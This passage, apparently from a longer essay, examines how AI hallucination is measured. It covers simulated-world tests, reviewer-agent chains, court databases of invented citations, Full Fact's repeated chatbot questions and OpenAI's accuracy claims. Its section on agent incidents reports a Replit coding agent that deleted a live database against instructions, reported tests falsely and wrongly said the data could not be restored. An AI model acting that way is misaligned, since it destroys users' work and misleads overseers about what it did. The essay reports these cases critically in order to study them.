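The nearest evidence on agents comes from *HalluWorld*, the test in which models answer questions about a simulated map. *HalluWorld* reports separate results for its 12 hardest settings, where at least five models gave false answers at least 20% of the time. Across these settings, reasoning lowered the average rate of false answers from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the setting where an accurate notice board seemed to distract Opus 4.6, its rate was 42.0% without reasoning and 46.1%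 with it. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had the lowest average at 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for the much newer GPT-5.5. Longer reasoning seems to help models a little with keeping track of a changing world, but some of the hardest errors remain.

### Review by a second model

A second model can read the first one's answer and correct it. Whether this works is easy to get wrong in a trial, as one widely scaled-up design shows. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, gave 310 prompts to a chain of three agents. The prompts were about invented subjects, such as the cuisine of a civilisation living beneath Mount Kilimanjaro. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first answer, and two agents running GPT-4o revised it in turn. Another GPT-4o agent then scored all three versions with

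S = (F + G − D − X) / 12

F is the density of factual claims, G counts references to supposed evidence, D counts disclaimers such as "fictional" or "myth", and X counts explicit statements that the subject isn't real. A lower score is supposed to mean less hallucination. The average score fell from about 0.001 for the first answer to −0.131 for the last, and scores fell on 302 of the 310 prompts.

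The score can fall without any false statement being removed, so this result may be weaker than it looks. In one published example, the evaluator recorded no factual claims or references to evidence in any of the three versions. The score still fell from 0 to −0.167, more than the average improvement, only because the last version contained disclaimers.

The instructions made such a drop almost certain, because Gosmar and Dahl told the first agent never to add disclaimers and told both reviewers to add them. A fair comparison would have let the first agent add disclaimers too, which might have produced much of the gain with one agent instead of three. The prompts were also requests for fabrication, such as describing an imaginary kingdom. A model that complies may simply be following instructions, so its response is poor evidence of how it handles an ordinary question. The same model also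 revised and graded the answers, so its grades probably favoured the kinds of changes it tended to make as a reviewer.

The revised text wasn't necessarily true either. When asked about the "lost Library of Avencord", which exists only in the prompt, the first agent described its elven architecture. The reviewer's version began "Legend tells of the grand Library of Avencord", which is also false because there is no such legend. This kind of framing still improved the score.

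The researchers have since corrected and tested their own method. The first version of the paper reported improvements of up to 2,737%, because it expressed the change as a percentage of a number close to zero. The new version drops these figures. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026; revised in August) reports a second, more informative trial, which ran all the agents on Llama 3.1 and used 217 realistic questions and 93 that ask for fabrication. The score improved by 6.1% of its possible range. Nearly all of that gain came from the first reviewer, and the second added essentially nothing. Added statements of context accounted for 83.5% of the improvement, while the density of factual claims went from 0.480 in the first version of the answers to 0.474 in the last.

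Three people also read the final answers to the 93 fabrication prompts and judged that 10 still presented the invented item as real. The first trial had no such independent check, though the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. They labelled only the final answers, so their labels don't show how many inventions the reviewers removed from the first drafts. Scores from judges in other model families matched the human labels better (a correlation of 0.77 in absolute value) than scores from the original Llama evaluator did (0.48). This supports the advice of Santilli and colleagues against having a model grade output from its own model family.

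The design also shows how a warning can disappear in a chain of agents. The first reviewer attached notes on what it found doubtful. Markers of these notes appeared in 99.7% of its messages but only 1.9% of the final answers, because the last agent was told to return clean text for the user. If another agent used that text to make a purchase, it would have no sign that the first reviewer had flagged doubts.

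To avoid running three models on every prompt, the system reused an earlier answer whenever a new prompt was similar enough, which eliminated 47.7% of the model calls. Reusing answers is risky because a similarity measure might treat different questions as the same, such as requests for hotels in Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, which differ by one word.

*Good Parenting is All You Need*, an older study that Gosmar and Dahl describe, had a clearer standard of truth. One agent wrote a blog post about Flipfloppidy, a Danish artist the researchers had made up, and another reviewed it. Across 4,900 runs, the stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, noticed almost every time that the artist was made up, and they corrected the text after feedback in 85% to 100% of cases. But the study tested only one invented name, and a fairly obvious one. Models handle invented items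 better than obscure real ones, so a reviewer would probably be worse at catching a wrong date for a minor painter.

Reviewers that have to judge real work from the text alone have done worse, as Kaddour and colleagues found with software patches. A reviewer that uses outside evidence has a better chance. In Jamshidi's quiz experiment, where the right answers were known, a defence that included such evidence reduced false claims, but it combined several measures, so the reduction can't be attributed to any one of them.

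The HalluHard judge's accuracy can be used to estimate how many unsupported claims a well-equipped checker could remove before the user saw the answer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 300 of them unsupported, and the checker misjudges about 12% of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It would remove 264 unsupported claims and miss 36, but it would also remove 84 supported ones. Of the 652 claims left, about 5.5% would be unsupported, down from 30%. This hypothetical calculation assumes that the 88% agreement found on ten answers holds elsewhere and is the same for supported and unsupported claims. The judge is cheap compared with human annotators. Its search calls for those ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model, while the two annotators needed around ten hours.

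Such a checker examines only claims that come with a source, so it misses any shaky statement that a model leaves uncited. It would have checked nothing in the Portland agent's report, which cited no sources. A developer could instead require an agent to link each statement in its report to the page or tool result that supports it, and have a program confirm that the agent opened that page. The program would reject "free cancellation" because the agent never opened the terms. It would still accept "Portland", though, because the agent could link to a real conference in Oregon.

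## What records of real use show

Outside the laboratory, an error is usually recorded because someone noticed it. Nobody knows how many answers the models gave in total, so these records can't give an error rate as a trial can, where researchers know how many answers they checked. A few organisations avoid this problem by putting their own questions to public chatbots and grading the replies.

### Invented citations in court

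Court decisions provide one of the most detailed public records of AI hallucination. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database run by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on content invented by AI. Most involve citations of cases that do not exist. An accusation from the other side is not enough for inclusion, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

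According to Vaquill, a legal technology company, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. One news report had put the US total at 1,598 by June, which is higher than the October count, and it probably mistook the worldwide total for the American one. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 cases worldwide on 4 June, and at about five new cases a day, that total would have reached 1,598 in the middle of the month.

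The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers were opposing a motion to dismiss an injury claim against an airline. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, mainly because the lawyers had failed to check the citations and then defended them, rather than because of the software.

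The database therefore records errors that a model made and a person failed to catch. If a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it, the error is never recorded. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The study tested the tools' output before any lawyer could check it, so those rates don't show what share of court filings contain invented cases.

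The entries also vary considerably. *Mata* counts as one case, although Charlotin records ten fabricated and seven misrepresented authorities in it. In an Australian appeal from May 2023, the court established that the authorities were fictitious but said only that the man "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. In a Brazilian case from the same spring, a lawyer had to pay 2,604 reais after filing a fable he had written with ChatGPT. The filing misused the court's time, but it is doubtful that a fable counts as a hallucination.

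The total has grown quickly. The first two figures in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin and the last from Vaquill.

| Date | Cases worldwide | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
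| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace of additions rose sharply after 2025 and then stayed the same, but this doesn't prove that the problem has levelled off. The dates show when cases entered the database, which depends partly on how fast one person and his contributors can find and read decisions. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about something that no longer surprises them.

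eDiscovery Today considers whether better detection could explain the growth in 2025, and doubts it, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. I­n practice, though, courts and opposing lawyers check the filings in front of them and have little reason to reopen old ones. If they all began checking citations in 2025, nearly all the new cases would date from 2025. Rules can have the same effect. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules under which filings must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule may prevent some false citations and expose others, so the number of cases could move either way while the models stay exactly as they were.

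### The same 22 questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the study began in mid-July, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report on it, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

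Full Fact's staff annotated the answers by hand and wrote reference answers for comparison. They used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and communicates uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
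- **Consistency:** whether the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave old figures as current.

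Several chatbots gave different answers on different days when asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly said 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they said 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, the rate before it rose to £9.95 in June 2025.

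One error involved correct arithmetic. On 4 August, Gemini gave the number of people who had crossed to the UK in small boats in the first half of the year as 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from a total of 14,526. But that total ran to the end of 1 August, so the answer also counted arrivals on that day. A reader who repeated the subtraction would have got the same number and perhaps trusted it more.

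Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, outdated or about something that had not happened yet. He was judging tone as a reader, not measuring stated confidence, but his observation agrees with the experiments on overconfidence. The changes in answers between days are a warning, much like the disagreement between repeated answers that semantic entropy measures, but someone who asks only once won't see them.

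Outsiders can't easily tell why a chatbot's answer changed. The chatbot may have sampled different words, found different web pages or received an update overnight. Asking each question ten times on the same day would help, because an overnight update couldn't explain differences among those answers.

If all five chatbots answered all 22 questions about British public life once a day for 70 days, Full Fact would have 7,700 answers. These answers would not be independent, because a chatbot that gives the wrong allowance one day will often give it again the next. They would be much better evidence of a chatbot's consistency than of its general reliability, because 22 questions are a small sample however often they are repeated.

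Full Fact's earlier work is closer to an incident log. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions dozens of major errors in a trial of chatbots assessing false claims. The charity's article on AI misinformation includes a case in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Such examples show that the error occurs in public use, but a list of them does not include a count of the images Grok identified correctly.

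### When one test has several error rates

Larger tests of news questions do report rates, which differ mainly because the tests count different things. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in almost half. That share is not a hallucination rate, because the criteria included sourcing and missing context.

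Forum AI, a company founded in 2025, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions before the US midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The failure rate therefore depends on whether it counts only factual errors or also bias and choice of sources.

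Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of all answers had at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The company's own AI model graded the answers. Forum AI says its judges match its experts far better than ordinary models do, but the chatbot companies could not check this against the underlying data, which Anthropic asked to see.

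Answer length may account for part of the differences, because an answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error. It might also help explain Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to hide factual errors. Counting errors per claim would show whether such answers are less accurate or just longer.

NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. In 2026, Full Fact found no repetition of core misinformation. The two results are compatible because NewsGuard tests provably false claims already in circulation, and new models came out in the year between the tests.

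### What OpenAI counted

Developers have access to far more conversations than any outside group. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported on 5 May that ChatGPT's new default model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes prompts" in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

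Both figures come from what OpenAI calls internal evaluations. The announcement omits the number of prompts, who or what graded the claims, and how many claims each model got wrong. Without these details, a patient asking about a drug dose can't tell how common false claims are, because a fall of 52.5% could mean that false claims per hundred answers went from 4 to 1.9, or from 40 to 19.

The number of false claims can also fall because answers get shorter, and OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter. Suppose the old model averaged 20 claims per answer, 2 of them false, and the new one averages 10, with 0.95 false. The number of false claims would fall by 52.5%, but the share of claims that are false would barely change, from 10% to 9.5%. The announcement doesn't rule this out, though there is no reason to think shorter answers explain the whole drop.

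An example in the same announcement shows that the number of errors found depends on the counting rule. A user asks whether a solution to √(x + 7) = x − 1 looks right. The solution contains an algebra mistake and arrives at x = 3. Both models first say the solution is correct, then notice that 3 does not satisfy the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that there is no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and gives the right answer, (3 + √33)/2. A grader who looks only at the conclusions finds one error in the older model's answer and none in the newer model's, but a grader who checks every claim also has to count the opening "Yes" as an error in both.

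The flagged conversations are the closest of these to real use, but they contain only errors that users noticed and reported. They are also selected for failure. If a model gets a question wrong half the time and the test set keeps only its failures, the same model will do better on a second attempt even though it hasn't changed. A fair comparison would have both models generate new answers for every flagged conversation.

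Another company's figure, say a 60% reduction, could not be ranked against OpenAI's because the two companies would have used different prompts, graders, web search settings and, most importantly, older models as baselines. The company with the smaller reduction might well have the more accurate model. OpenAI's claim of an improvement over its predecessor is believable, since recall benchmarks run by outsiders also show large falls in confident errors, but OpenAI is the only source for the size of the improvement.

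### Agents that lost their users' data

Records of agents are even more limited. Two incidents from July 2025 became well known because the users published accounts of them. In both cases, the agent's explanation of its own behavior needs to be kept separate from the other evidence.

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. He also said it had earlier filled a database with 4,000 invented people and given false reports about tests. The agent told him the deleted data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

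Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion, and the successful restoration shows that the agent's claim about it was false. The public evidence otherwise consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, not a complete log. The weakest evidence is the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated. The agent produced that explanation after Lemkin confronted it, the same way it produces any other text, and nothing outside the chat supports it.

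In the other incident, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The session he published shows the agent issuing a command to create the folder, assuming it had worked, and then moving the files. Neither Gupta nor the agent could find them afterward. Gupta concluded that the folder had never existed and that the move commands had overwritten the files one after another. His explanation is plausible, but the published session doesn't establish every step of it. If he is right, listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have shown that the folder didn't exist.

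The agent then said that it had failed him completely and had been grossly incompetent. Like the admission Sánchez got from Fable 5, this apology came after the fact and is hardly evidence of what went wrong.

Yang and colleagues had firmer evidence in the case of the missing database tables because they could compare the agent's report with the code it had delivered, without relying on the agent's explanation. All three cases involve software, where a missing file or a failed restart reveals the error. An invented figure in a market report leaves no such trace, and the user may never find out. The public record of agent hallucination therefore probably overrepresents coding errors and accidents dramatic enough to share.

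### From counts to rates

The number of recorded errors is the product of three quantities:

C = N · r · d

Here N is the number of uses, r is the share of uses that contain a hallucination, and d is the share of those hallucinations that someone catches and records. Incident lists give only C, the number of hallucinations caught and recorded.

The number of filings with invented cases that courts record can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts record a tenth of these, or 100. The next year, lawyers prepare a million such filings, but better models and more checking have cut the rate to 0.4%. If courts still record a tenth, they record 400, four times as many as the year before, although the rate has fallen by more than half. The recorded number can also fall while the rate rises, if people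 grow used to the tools and stop checking.

A random audit would directly measure how many court filings cite invented cases. If a court system drew 2,000 recent filings at random, checked every citation and found invented cases in ten of the filings, the estimated rate would be 0.5%, with a margin of error from about 0.2% to 0.9%. To calculate the rate among AI-assisted filings, the auditors would also need to know which lawyers had used AI, and some would not admit it.

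Two independent checks of the same court filings can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose opposing lawyers find 40 filings with invented cases, a citation-checking program finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The lawyers caught 20 of the program's 50, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all such filings, the total is about 100. The two checks together found 70, so both missed about 30. The true number is higher if both tend to catch the same obvious inventions, which they probably do.

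A developer could publish the equivalent for its chatbot: how many conversations it sampled at random, how many claims the graders checked, how many they found false, how often the model abstained, and how often people disagreed with the graders. It would also have to report the same figures for the older model, and report high-stakes conversations separately so that millions of harmless ones don't hide them.

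For agents, it is natural to calculate the hallucination rate per run, separately for each type of task. Auditors would pick completed runs at random, including those whose users were satisfied, and compare the agent's final report with its tool calls and the resulting state of the files, accounts or bookings. In a case like the Portland trip, they would also have to contact the traveller, because the log doesn't show that the city was wrong.
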